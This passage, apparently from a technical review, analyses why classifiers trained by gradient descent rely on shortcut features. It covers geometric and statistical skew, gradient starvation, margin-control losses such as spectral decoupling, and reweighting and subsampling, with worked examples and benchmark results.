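- Some classifier that uses only the stable features makes no errors, in training or at test time.
- The stable features have the same distribution in training and at test time.
- Among examples with the same label, the stable features and the shortcut are independent.
- In training, the shortcut takes only two values, +B and −B.
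- The input lists the stable features and the shortcut separately instead of mixing them.

Each condition rules out a less basic cause of failure. To show what can happen without the last condition, the researchers drew a line in one colour channel of every training image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 percentage points. The network had learned to use a faint copy of the picture in that channel, so the line affected its answers. When the channel contained only the line, brightening it did not reduce accuracy.

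### Geometric skew

On real data, the weight norm needed to separate the classes grows with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues represented each image of a handwritten digit with 50,000 random features and computed the maximum-margin classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Its norm grew as they added images, and the same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10. They did not derive this growth mathematically, but they suspect that larger samples contain more unusual images, which are harder to classify with a given margin.

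The stable-feature weights need a larger norm to fit more examples, which favours the shortcut. Let N_n be the smallest norm of these weights that gives all n training examples a margin of at least 1, and let N_k be the smallest norm that does this for the k exceptions alone. Since k is much smaller than n, N_k is smaller than N_n. This gap is the **geometric skew**.

A classifier can exploit the gap by taking the weights that fit the exceptions and doubling them, so that each exception gets a margin of 2 from the stable features. The background then adds 1 to every ordinary margin and subtracts 1 from every exception's. All margins are at least 1, as long as the weights that fit the exceptions do not push any ordinary example below zero. The squared norm is

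4N_k² + 1/B²,

which has the same form as the 4k/d + 1/B² of the model with noise features.

The maximum-margin classifier can't have a larger norm than this, which limits how little it can use the background. If the background contributes s = B·w_z to the ordinary margins, with s between 0 and 1, the stable features must contribute at least 1 − s to every margin. That takes a norm of at least (1 − s)·N_n. For an upper limit on s, note that the stable features must give each exception a margin of at least 1 + s, which takes a norm of at least (1 + s)·N_k, while the whole classifier has a norm of at most N_n. With r = N_k/N_n, the two limits are

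1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4B²N_n²)) ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The lower limit also requires N_k to be less than about half the norm needed for the ordinary examples, which guarantees that s is positive. Nagarajan and colleagues give the lower limit as 1 − 2√r in their main text, but their proof yields this stronger version. When the background has a large scale and r = 0.1, the weaker limit is 0.37 and the stronger one is 0.8. The upper limit is useful when the skew is small. It keeps s below 0.11 at r = 0.9 and forces s to zero when there is no skew.

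We can check these limits on the cow and camel model by counting its noise features as part of the stable block. If the noise vectors are orthogonal, the squared norm needed to fit m photographs without the background is m/(d + m), so the noise is what makes the norm grow with m in this model. For 1,000 photographs, 100 exceptions, 20,000 noise features and B = 10, N_n is 0.218, N_k is 0.071 and r is 0.32. The background's contribution must then lie between 0.21 and 2.09, and the exact calculation for the same numbers gave 0.65.

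The limits apply to any easy task, but they are loose. As Puli and colleagues object, the limits also do not show how many exceptions the classifier gets wrong, which depends on how much of the stable block's contribution carries over to new examples.

### Geometric skew outside the noise model

An experiment on health data suggests that geometric skew can arise without thousands of noise features. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict obesity level from 20 features, such as height, weight and habits. In the original data, whether a person mostly used public transport was almost unrelated to the label. The maximum-margin classifier gave this feature 0.8% of the total weight norm and made no test errors.

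They then selected a biased training set in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The feature's weight rose to 12% of the norm. The new classifier got 99.5% of test examples right when the shortcut matched the label, but 57.2% when it did not. The biased training set was smaller than the original, but a shortage of data alone would not explain such a large difference between the two groups. With 20 features and 591 people, a linear model has little capacity to memorise individuals through random noise, so the growing norm probably reflects people close to the boundary between the classes.

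Geometric skew can also produce a shortcut that people wouldn't notice by looking at the images. In another experiment, the researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green, independently of the label. They put 95% of the brightness of each bluish image in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and did the opposite for greenish images. Adding the two channels recovers the original picture in both cases. Subtracting green from blue gives a positive copy of a bluish picture but a negative of a greenish one. A classifier that uses this difference is right on bluish images and tends to be wrong on greenish ones, so its output acts as a shortcut even though colour and label are unrelated.

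When 0.1% of the training images (about 20) were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy on greenish test images fell by at least 20 percentage points. The drop was smaller when 10% were greenish. The geometric-skew explanation is informal here because the theorem covers only linear models.

### Statistical skew

Even where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, as it does without noise features, gradient descent approaches it so slowly that the background still matters after long training. Nagarajan and colleagues solve a small case exactly, with the exponential loss, very small steps and all weights starting at zero. If the background has scale B = 1 and 10% of the photographs are exceptions, the margins are

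- w_y + w_z = log(1 + 1.8t) on ordinary photographs,
- w_y − w_z = log(1 + 0.2t) on exceptions,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The weights follow from these two equations.

| t | Animal, w_y | Background, w_z | Ratio w_z/w_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.31 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

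At the start, every example has the same loss and an equally large gradient. The ordinary photographs outnumber the exceptions nine to one, so the background weight grows at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the rate of the animal weight, which is how the model learns the correlation. The loss then falls more slowly on the exceptions, so their gradients become larger than those of the ordinary photographs, until the two groups' effects on the background weight almost cancel. At that point the background contributes ½·log 9, or about 1.10.

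Gradient descent never removes this weight on the background. The background's share of the output falls only because the weight on the animal keeps growing, slowly, as log t.

The general theorem covers any easy task in which the stable features have the same distribution in both groups. Let p = (n − k)/n be the share of ordinary examples. Up to constants, the ratio of the background's contribution to the stable features' contribution lies between

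log[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / log t and log[p/(1 − p)] / log t.

Both expressions are zero when the groups are equal in size, and both increase as exceptions become rarer. Reducing exceptions from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the second numerator, from 2.2 to 4.6, so reaching a given ratio takes roughly the square of the original time.

In the exact solution, statistical skew causes no errors on ordinary test data, because the exceptions have a positive margin at every t above zero. The model can still fail on data that differs from the training set. At t = 100, for instance, a background four times as strong as in training would outweigh the animal, and the model would classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

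A background with a larger scale in training makes the model get the exceptions wrong at first. But the background's contribution can't exceed ½·log 9 at any scale, so the animal's contribution overtakes it early, at about t = 3 if B is very large. Statistical skew therefore better explains why a model still relies partly on a shortcut than why it gets most new exceptions wrong after long training.

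### The duplication experiment

The two skews usually occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. They took 30,000 images of digits and made two copies of each, one whose shortcut matched the label and one whose shortcut contradicted it. These 60,000 images were the control set, which had neither skew. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000 images.

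Duplication acts like a larger fixed weight on the matching examples, so the maximum-margin classifier is the same for both sets.

The researchers trained a fully connected network on each set, then varied the shortcut's strength and its link to the label at test time. The network trained on the duplicated set was more sensitive to these changes. A ResNet behaved similarly on a version of CIFAR-10 with a coloured line as the shortcut. Both CIFAR-10 sets were built from 5,000 distinct images, with 50,000 images in the control set and 455,000 in the skewed one.

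Duplication adds no new pictures, so the difference must come from the frequencies and their effect on training, not from harder examples in the larger group. However, the ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 control set was not fully robust either, which Nagarajan and colleagues take as a sign of further causes specific to neural networks.

They also tested the idea with a linear model on the obesity data, using two training sets of 500 examples in which duplicates raised the matching group's share to 75% in one and 85% in the other. After 10,000 passes, far more than the model needed to fit every example, the shortcut weight was still shrinking towards its limit near zero. It shrank more slowly in the set with the 85% share.

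### Gradient starvation

A related explanation is that learning the shortcut shrinks the gradient left for learning the stable feature. Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term **gradient starvation** in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of feature imbalance in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

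They illustrate it with a small network trained on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could only just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight penalties and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

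An example with margin m has weight 1/(1 + exp(m)) in the gradient. Once the horizontal coordinate gives every point a large margin, hardly any gradient remains for the network to learn the vertical one.

When a shortcut has exceptions, however, those exceptions keep supplying gradient. Take 90 ordinary photographs and 10 exceptions, and suppose the model has learned only the background, which contributes log 9, or about 2.2. Each ordinary photograph then contributes a gradient of size 0.1 and each exception 0.9, so each group totals 9. The two totals cancel on the background weight but add up to 18 on the animal weight, compared with 50 at the start of training. The shortcut has cut the animal's gradient by about two thirds, but the model can still learn the animal.

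Noise features can end this supply. With 300 of them, a gradient step raises an exception's margin about 15 times as much through its own noise (0.9 × 300 = 270 times the step size) as through the animal (18 times the step size). The exceptions soon have large margins too, and then contribute little to the gradient. This fits the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, in which the model moved from the background to the animal only when there were no noise features. In this setting, the shortcut permanently deprives the stable feature of gradient only if the model also memorises the exceptions.

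### The theorem on starvation and its assumption

Pezeshki and colleagues study very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their parameters. They define features as the principal directions of the matrix of gradients, with one row per training example, and give each feature a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained model's response to feature 2. This definition compares models after training, at the minimum of cross-entropy plus a weight penalty, rather than during it.

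Their theorem concerns two examples and two features. Each example consists almost entirely of its own feature, with a small amount δ of the other mixed in. Under some approximations, the stronger feature, feature 1, starves the weaker one. Feature 1 supplies a little of the second example's margin, and it supplies more as it gets stronger, which leaves less for feature 2 to supply.

Puli and colleagues object that the assumption behind this result fails in their linear task. If each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, any two examples must be nearly orthogonal. In their simulation, with B = 10, two photographs with the same animal and background have an inner product of 101 plus the inner product of their noise vectors, so the total exceeds 101 for about half of such pairs. Yet spectral decoupling, the penalty on the model's outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their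 theory, gives perfect test accuracy on these data, and Puli and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot explain its success.

The objection is sound, and it applies well beyond this task. A shortcut is useful because many examples share it, whereas the theorem assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to a single example. Pezeshki and colleagues say that the same reasoning extends to larger blocks of features, but the theorem does not prove this. The objection does not affect the simpler observation that well-classified examples contribute little gradient, which holds for cross-entropy in general.

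### What remains at the maximum-margin limit

As the weight penalty in the two-example model shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier. In this limit, moderately weaker features are no longer starved, but a very dominant feature still suppresses others. With δ = 0.1, both examples have a margin of exactly 1 as long as the squared strength of feature 1 is less than about 12 times that of feature 2, and the response to feature 2 stays at 0.89 throughout that range. At a ratio of 100, the response falls to 0.50.

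| Effect | At the maximum-margin limit | After finite training |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew | gives the shortcut weight if the skew is large enough | also present |
| Statistical skew | none | the shortcut's share falls like 1/log t |
| Gradient starvation (two-example model) | only if one feature is much stronger | weaker features can also lose out to moderately stronger ones, with a small weight penalty standing in for finite training |

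Nagarajan and colleagues argue that, on easy tasks, statistical and geometric skew probably account for every failure of linear models trained by gradient descent. Longer training reduces statistical skew, but it can't remove geometric skew, because even the classifier that training converges to uses the shortcut.

It can be hard to judge from a model's weights how close it is to the limit. In the exact solution above, Bao's cosine measure of alignment is already 0.97 at t = 100, when the background still contributes a quarter as much as the animal. A background with a larger scale would be even harder to detect this way, because a smaller weight would make the same contribution.

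Statistical skew may also help explain why the model in Puli and colleagues' main simulation got more new exceptions wrong than the maximum-margin classifier should. If training had not converged, the model would still rely on the background more than that classifier does. But the theorem on statistical skew assumes there is no geometric skew, and the simulation has noise features that can fit the exceptions. No result here shows how long the background's influence lasts when both skews are present.

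## Loss functions that hold margins down

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. Puli and colleagues propose margin control, which uses losses that are lowest at a particular margin and rise beyond it, so that training pushes every example toward the same margin. A classifier that uses only the animal already has the same margin, w_y, on every photograph.

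### Equal margins with fewer dimensions than examples

If a linear classifier has fewer dimensions than there are training photographs and gives every photograph the same margin b, then with probability 1 it has w_y = b and every other weight at zero (Puli and colleagues, Theorem 2).

Counting equations shows why. The classifier has to satisfy

- w_y + B·w_z + (noise contribution) = b on each ordinary photograph,
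- w_y − B·w_z + (noise contribution) = b on each exception.

These are n equations in d + 2 unknowns, and a model that uses only the animal satisfies all of them. In any other solution, the noise weights would have to add exactly the same amount to every photograph within each group, ordinary and exception. With random noise vectors, this is possible only if d + 2 is larger than n. The argument holds only if there is at least one exception, because otherwise the background and the animal are interchangeable.

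Unlike with the maximum margin, the scale of the background and the rarity of the exceptions don't matter when all margins are equal. In the earlier example with 10 exceptions and 298 noise features, the maximum-margin classifier gets about 1% of new exceptions right, while the only classifier with equal margins gets all of them right.

### Four losses with a best margin

With ℓ(m) again standing for the cross-entropy of an example with margin m, the four margin-control losses are:

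- **Damped:** ℓ(m/(1 + exp(m/T))), where T is a constant.
- **Stitched:** ℓ(m) up to a margin of u, and ℓ(2u − m) above it.
- **Log penalty:** ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²).
- **Spectral decoupling:** ℓ(m) + λm². In *Gradient Starvation*, this penalty on the squared output replaces the usual one on the weights.

The table gives their values for T = 1, u = 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Loss | Best margin | Loss at m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
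|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Damped | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stitched | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 8.00 |
| Log penalty | 2.65 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Spectral decoupling | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 10.00 |

The damped loss shrinks a large margin before applying cross-entropy. The shrunken value peaks at 0.278T, when the margin is 1.278T. (The main text of Puli and colleagues gives 0.278T as the best margin, but that is the value after damping.) At very large margins, this loss levels off at about 0.69, so its gradient is almost zero. The stitched loss reflects cross-entropy at u, so a margin above u has the same loss as one equally far below it. The two penalties limit the margin because they eventually outgrow the gain from increasing it, which shrinks exponentially.

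If the model relies on the background, the ordinary photographs have larger margins than the exceptions. Under cross-entropy, the ordinary photographs keep pushing the background weight up, though more and more weakly. Under a loss with a best margin, they push the weight down once their margins exceed that value. The exceptions also push it down, because their margins are still too small.

Theorem 2 gives a complete guarantee for spectral decoupling in the linear model. The loss is convex and lowest when every margin has the best value. With fewer dimensions than examples, only the classifier that relies on the animal alone achieves that, so gradient descent with small enough steps must converge to it. It also converges quickly, because the minimum is at a finite distance and the weights don't have to grow like log t.

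In Puli and colleagues' main simulation, margin control reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy stayed below 50% after 100,000. This confirms the theorem but is weaker evidence about why cross-entropy failed. The exact maximum-margin classifier should also have done well at those sizes, so the margin-control losses may have helped by avoiding cross-entropy's slow convergence.

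### Results on the benchmarks

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on the three benchmarks, using a ResNet50 for the images and the language model BERT for the comments. In each dataset, more than 75% of examples have the same label, so forcing the same margin on every example could push a model to predict that label for all inputs. They therefore used class-specific versions of the losses. The class-specific version of spectral decoupling penalises the squared distance between the output and a target for each class, with λ = 0.1 and the targets chosen by validation.

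They compared these losses with two methods that train in two stages. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with group labels available for tuning and early stopping, then without them.

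| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Damped | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
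| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |

Every margin-control loss beat standard training on every dataset, in both settings. The advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels, where models were selected by accuracy averaged over the two classes. In that setting, Just Train Twice did worse than standard training on CelebA and CivilComments. An epoch of margin control on CelebA took about 20 minutes, the same as standard training, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

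However, each figure is the average of only two runs with different random seeds. For standard training on CelebA with group labels, the reported standard deviation is 9.4 points, so the two runs must have differed by at least 13 points, which is more than the 8.6-point gain from spectral decoupling. The Waterbirds result is more reliable, with a gain of 9.7 points and standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.4.

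CelebA also lacks a perfect stable feature. Puli and colleagues trained with the damped loss on a version with equal groups, which removes the shortcut, but worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. Many of the misclassified images had wrong labels, such as blond people labelled as not blond. The gains on CelebA therefore fall outside the conditions of the theorem.

Class-specific targets add more settings to tune. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) uses a separate penalty strength and target for each class, so a two-class task has four settings. In one experiment, its authors tuned these settings directly on the test data, which makes the class-specific version look better than it would in practice.

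### With more dimensions than examples

Networks like these have far more parameters than training examples, so Theorem 2 does not apply to them. In an overparametrised linear model, many classifiers have equal margins. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training with a weight penalty can lead to a good one.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with spectral decoupling converges to the smallest weights that give every example the margin that minimises its loss. For any λ, this is the classifier that the squared loss produces, up to scale. In the earlier example with 20,000 noise features, the maximum-margin classifier also gives every example the same margin, so spectral decoupling would produce the same classifier and fail in the same way.

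The failure sets in gradually as the number of noise features passes the number of examples. If the animal and the background leave example i short of the target margin by h_i, making up every shortfall exactly through the noise takes a squared norm of about Σh_i²/(d − n). The formulas from the worked example therefore still hold if we replace d with d − n. For 1,000 photographs, 100 exceptions and B = 10, with the margin scaled to 1, they give:

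| Noise features, d | Animal's contribution | Background's contribution | New exceptions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 998 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,200 | 0.64 | 0.29 | about 77% |
| 1,500 | 0.42 | 0.46 | about 47% |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.58 | about 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0% |

With equal margins, the background outweighs the animal once there are about 1,450 noise features, compared with about 740 for the maximum-margin classifier. Margin control therefore roughly doubles this threshold but does not remove it.

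The original derivation of spectral decoupling, in *Gradient Starvation*, has the same limit. The paper describes training in terms of one coefficient per example and shows that, with the penalty on the outputs, each coefficient evolves independently of the others. The coefficients all follow the same equation, so they settle at the same value and every example gets the same margin. But they are fully independent only if the model can set each example's margin separately, which takes at least as many dimensions as examples. A model with that many dimensions can give every example the same margin and still rely on the shortcut.

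### The squared loss also favours the shortcut

A separate objection applies even with unlimited data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the tendency toward large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, because models also rely on shortcuts when trained on the squared loss, which penalises margins above 1.

Their data consist of clusters, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. Cluster k makes up a share π_k of the data and is centred on μ_k, with variance σ_k² in every direction. If the centres are at right angles to each other, a linear model trained on the squared loss gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

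π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²), where V = Σ π_i σ_i².

The sign of the weight matches the cluster's label. V is the average variance within clusters, and it decides whether the size of a cluster matters. When V is close to zero, π_k cancels and the weight is 1/‖μ_k‖ for common and rare clusters alike. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, both centred at distance 1 from the origin:

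| Within-cluster variance, V | Weight for the 45% cluster | Weight for the 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Lim and colleagues then prove that spectral decoupling has the same decision boundary as the squared loss in the limit of large λ. A strong penalty keeps all outputs near zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line, log 2 − m/2. Adding λm² gives

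λ(m − 1/(4λ))² + a constant,

which is a squared loss with a target margin of 1/(4λ) instead of 1. The target changes the size of the weights but not their direction.

They tested this on four clusters in the plane with a small one-hidden-layer network. They write the penalty as λm²/2, so their λ is twice what it would be if the same penalty were written as λm². At λ = 1, the boundary under spectral decoupling had converged to the one under the squared loss, and both boundaries leaned toward the larger clusters. Their ResNet-18 still favoured the shortcut under both losses.

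The theorem of Puli and colleagues and this result are compatible because they assume different data. Variance in every direction includes the direction of the animal, so the stable feature in these clusters is blurred. Suppose the animal feature is y plus noise of variance σ_y², the background has no noise, and 10% of photographs are exceptions. With unlimited data, the squared loss gives

- animal: 0.36/(0.36 + σ_y²),
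- background: 0.8σ_y²/(0.36 + σ_y²).

The background gets no weight when σ_y = 0, as Theorem 2 requires, but it gets some weight with any blur (σ_y > 0). The next table compares the resulting errors on new exceptions with those of plain cross-entropy. With unlimited data of this kind, plain cross-entropy finds the most accurate predictor.

| Blur, σ_y | Animal alone | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
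|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 19% |
| 1 | 16% | 54% | 89% |

With a blurred feature and plenty of data, a strong output penalty therefore makes the network rely more on the shortcut. This supports the objection but doesn't invalidate the benchmark results, which used λ = 0.1 on finite datasets that the networks could memorise. Some of the class-specific settings are close to the squared loss, because targets of +1 and −1 turn the penalty into a squared loss added to cross-entropy.

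### Weight penalties and simple backgrounds

Blur in the inputs and a penalty on the weights have closely related effects under the squared loss. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression with many core and background dimensions, where the label depends linearly on the core dimensions plus random error. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the core part of an input with an independent one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label, so a positive covariance can only come from the background. For example, they put a truck in front of a boat's background and measure how strongly the output still indicates "boat".

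With more examples than dimensions and no weight penalty, this measure averages exactly zero over the random errors in the labels, because least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that averages zero. The result complements Theorem 2 by showing that random errors in the labels are harmless on average here, whereas random errors in the stable feature are not.

A weight penalty introduces reliance on the background. Suppose there is one core feature and one background feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is α. The general formula then reduces to

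C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where C is the measure of reliance and τ is an effective penalty that grows with the actual one. With α = 0.8, C is 0 at τ = 0, 0.11 at τ = 0.1, 0.20 at τ = 0.6 and 0.05 at τ = 10. It eventually falls because a very strong penalty shrinks every output toward zero. In the formula for the weights, τ enters exactly as extra noise of variance τ in every input dimension would, which is also the role of V in the clusters of Lim and colleagues.

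Bombari and Mondelli's upper bounds also give a precise meaning to a "simple" background. A background is simple if most of its variance lies along a few directions, as with a blue sea that looks similar in every picture. Because the variance along these directions is large, the model can use them with small weights, which the penalty hardly affects. To test this, Bombari and Mondelli spread the background's variance more evenly across directions in CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. The more evenly they spread it, the less the trained model relied on the background.

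Tuning the penalty for average accuracy does not stop the model from relying on the background. When there are enough examples per dimension and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss provably lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and still rising. This is because the background helps on test data in which boats usually appear at sea.

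Overparametrised models can rely on shortcuts even without an explicit weight penalty. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very large random-feature model trained on the squared loss makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a positive weight penalty, even if the model's own penalty is zero. This built-in penalty equals the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, times a measure of how nonlinear the activation function is. With 800 dimensions and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the model relied on the background. For a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005, and the model's reliance on the background was close to zero.

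### Do large learning rates and weight decay control margins?

Well-tuned standard training can sometimes match the margin-control losses. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Standard training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of the combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, once the researchers had tuned the loss's own settings using group labels.

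Their explanation is that large values of both make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing. The best standard model came from the 13th pass of a run with large values. Its loss was about 0.4 in both the shortcut group and the leftover group, in training and at test time. If all examples had the same loss, 0.4 would correspond to a margin of about 0.7. In a run with a lower learning rate, the leftover group had a clearly higher loss. This fits the idea of margin control, but it compares two runs on one dataset, and early stopping also helped keep the margins small.

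In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the learning rate much more widely. In most of their experiments, they used no weight penalty and trained every model until it fitted the whole training set. Higher learning rates still reduced reliance on shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour matches its class in 97.5% of training images, a ResNet18 scored between 68% and 92%, depending on the learning rate, on test images where colour was unrelated to class.

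Another proposed mechanism is nearly the opposite. A network learns the shortcut first, and a large learning rate then makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on the exceptions. Suppose the ordinary examples have a margin of g and the exceptions −g, with nine ordinary examples for each exception. At g = 1, the exceptions supply 23% of the total gradient. At g = 5, they supply 94%, because the ordinary examples' gradients are close to zero. The large learning rate thus acts like a temporary reweighting towards the exceptions, and the large steps that follow can break up the parts of the network that detect the shortcut.

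Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy rose with the peak share of the training loss that came from exceptions, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause. They also tested the margin explanation by dividing the average loss on ordinary examples by the average loss on exceptions. Equal margins would give a ratio near 1. On Colored MNIST, the ratio was 0.0039 at a low learning rate and 0.0034 at a high one. On Double MNIST, where a brighter second digit is the shortcut, it was 0.0095 at the low rate and 0.0000074 at the high one. The more robust models had less equal losses, so margin control can't be the general reason why large learning rates help. It may still apply to the CelebA run, which stopped while the loss was around 0.4.

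The same experiments compared changing the learning rate with other changes to training. The table shows a ResNet18's highest test accuracy across the settings tried for each change. In MNIST-CIFAR, the label depends on a CIFAR-10 picture, and a digit beside it is the shortcut. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

| What the researchers varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
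|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Weight penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Weight penalty with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A weight penalty alone did almost as well as a high learning rate, and slightly better on Double MNIST. The linear theory does not predict this, but its norm comparison assumes fixed features. A network can change its features during training, so the comparison may not hold.

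## Reweighting, subsampling and signals of memorisation

Margin-control losses treat all examples of a class alike. Most other remedies treat the exceptions differently, usually by giving them more weight in the loss. On separable data, fixed weights don't change the classifier that a linear model converges to. Reweighting can therefore help only while training is still far from convergence, or when something prevents the model from fitting all its training data.

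### How the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the factor strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the two. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it a little.)

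The predictions began to converge only long after the networks had fitted every training example. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to converge. Reweighting can therefore seem to work in practice because training stops early.

Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels, so that no classifier could predict the label of every new image. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later used the implicit bias of gradient descent to explain why the weights' effect fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reports consistent results.

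A penalty on the weight norm restored some of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory. Multiplying an example's loss by 256 is equivalent to shifting its margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which matters as long as a penalty keeps margins small, and dropout doesn't penalise large network weights. Byrd and Lipton saw it as a practical problem that the effect of a given importance weight depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

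Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the training loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until convergence, usual weight penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
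| Until convergence, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It kept the networks from fitting every training example, so the choice of loss determined which examples they got wrong. Networks trained on the average loss had low accuracy on the rare groups, unlike those trained with group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO helped even without the strong penalty.

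The strong penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". Early stopping did, and with it group DRO reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for the average loss.

### The right weight when the data are not separable

Reweighting remains useful when a model is too small to fit all its data. This is often the case in last-layer retraining, which freezes a network and refits only its final linear layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for two classes of unequal size, using the squared loss and normally distributed features. If the rare class makes up a share π of n examples and the last layer has d features, with d below n, the weight on the rare class should be

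(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1]·(d/n)/(2π − d/n).

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual choice of weight. With π = 0.2 and d/n = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the full formula gives a weight of 7. Once d/n reaches 2π, no finite weight makes the model equally accurate on both classes.

At these values, and with class centres two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the best weight gives 5.5% error on both classes. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal gives 9.1%, because it leaves fewer examples per feature. These results are for classes rather than shortcut groups, but they show that subsampling is not better in general. Subsampling does better when the model can fit all the training data.

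### Why discarding examples works

Reweighting keeps every constraint of the maximum-margin problem, whereas subsampling deletes some of them and so can change the solution.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. With subsampling, making the models larger lowered both errors.

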